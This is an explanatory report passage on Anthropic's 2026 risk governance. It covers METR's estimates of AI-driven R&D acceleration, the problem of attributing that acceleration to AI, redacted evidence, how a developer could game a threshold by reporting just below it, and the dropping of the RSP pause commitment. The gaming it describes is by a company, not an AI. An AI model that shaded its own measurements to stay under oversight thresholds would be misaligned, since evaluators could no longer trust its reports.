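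There is a good case for acting on expectations. Test scores show faster progress only after the research behind it has finished, and Anthropic has admitted that it once recognised a significant acceleration only in hindsight. Its August report put the acceleration below a factor of 2, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed that threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not yet crossed it.

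The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check an expectation. The filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic had in mind or how much acceleration it expected. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details could show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the public still has to rely on METR's and Anthropic's judgement.

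### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. According to Infobae, METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. Staff estimated in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered this very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same factor. Other causes probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

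METR's 80% figure makes a large difference if the criterion is read strictly, as requiring AI's contribution alone to double the rate of progress. If AI accounts for 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, other factors alone would have raised the rate to about 1.2. AI then made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, which is less than a doubling. The total acceleration would have to be about 2.7 for AI's contribution to amount to a doubling, which is just inside METR's interval.

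When the effects of several causes multiply, each cause's share of the total increase depends on the order in which they are counted. Suppose better management makes progress 1.25 times as fast and AI makes it 1.6 times as fast, so together they double it. AI accounts for 60% of the increase if it is counted first and 75% if it is counted second. A criterion that depends on attribution should therefore include a method for calculating it.

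### Missed changes, gaming and dropped commitments

Written criteria cover only the changes somebody has thought of. A criterion about criminals using AI, for example, would not have covered the July breach of Hugging Face. An organisation can reduce this problem by keeping the right to act when no criterion has been met. Anthropic's April revision stated more clearly that the company could pause development whenever it thought this appropriate. But such a right does not commit the company to act, and it gives outsiders little help in predicting what the company will do.

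Criteria also invite gaming. If passing a level has burdensome consequences, whoever does the measuring has a reason to keep the result just below it. With estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, a developer could report a result below a threshold of 2 without falsifying anything. In November, Anthropic declared the threshold met, although it could have used the same evidence to say otherwise. Still, an outside evaluator with access to the raw data is a sensible protection.

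Competition can also lead a company to rewrite its criteria. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Under the new version, it would not stop developing a model it considered dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, argues that this broke promises many people had based important decisions on, and calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

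Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the revision. It had found preset capability levels far more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't strong evidence that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished. Governments had also been slow to act, and a single company might be unable to build some of the safeguards for later levels. The policy adds that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

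The argument against pausing alone depends on how much loss the pause would prevent. Suppose a pause costs a developer 10 units. If all developers pausing together would prevent a loss of 40, the pause is worthwhile whenever the probability of the danger is above 25%. If one developer pausing alone would prevent a loss of only 8, the pause is not worthwhile even if the danger is certain. The argument is fairly strong if rivals are close behind and would carry on, but a company could use it against almost any costly precaution. It also leaves out the effect of a promise to pause on rivals, who may be more willing to hold back if they can rely on others to do the same.

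The ambiguity of the levels is a weaker reason to drop the commitment, because it can equally be a reason to act early, as Anthropic did with its biological safeguards for Claude Opus 4.

Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic was therefore still willing to pause releases after dropping its commitment, but outsiders had little basis for predicting when it would. Pausing general release need not slow the company's research, because the acceleration that METR measured came partly from unreleased models that staff use internally.
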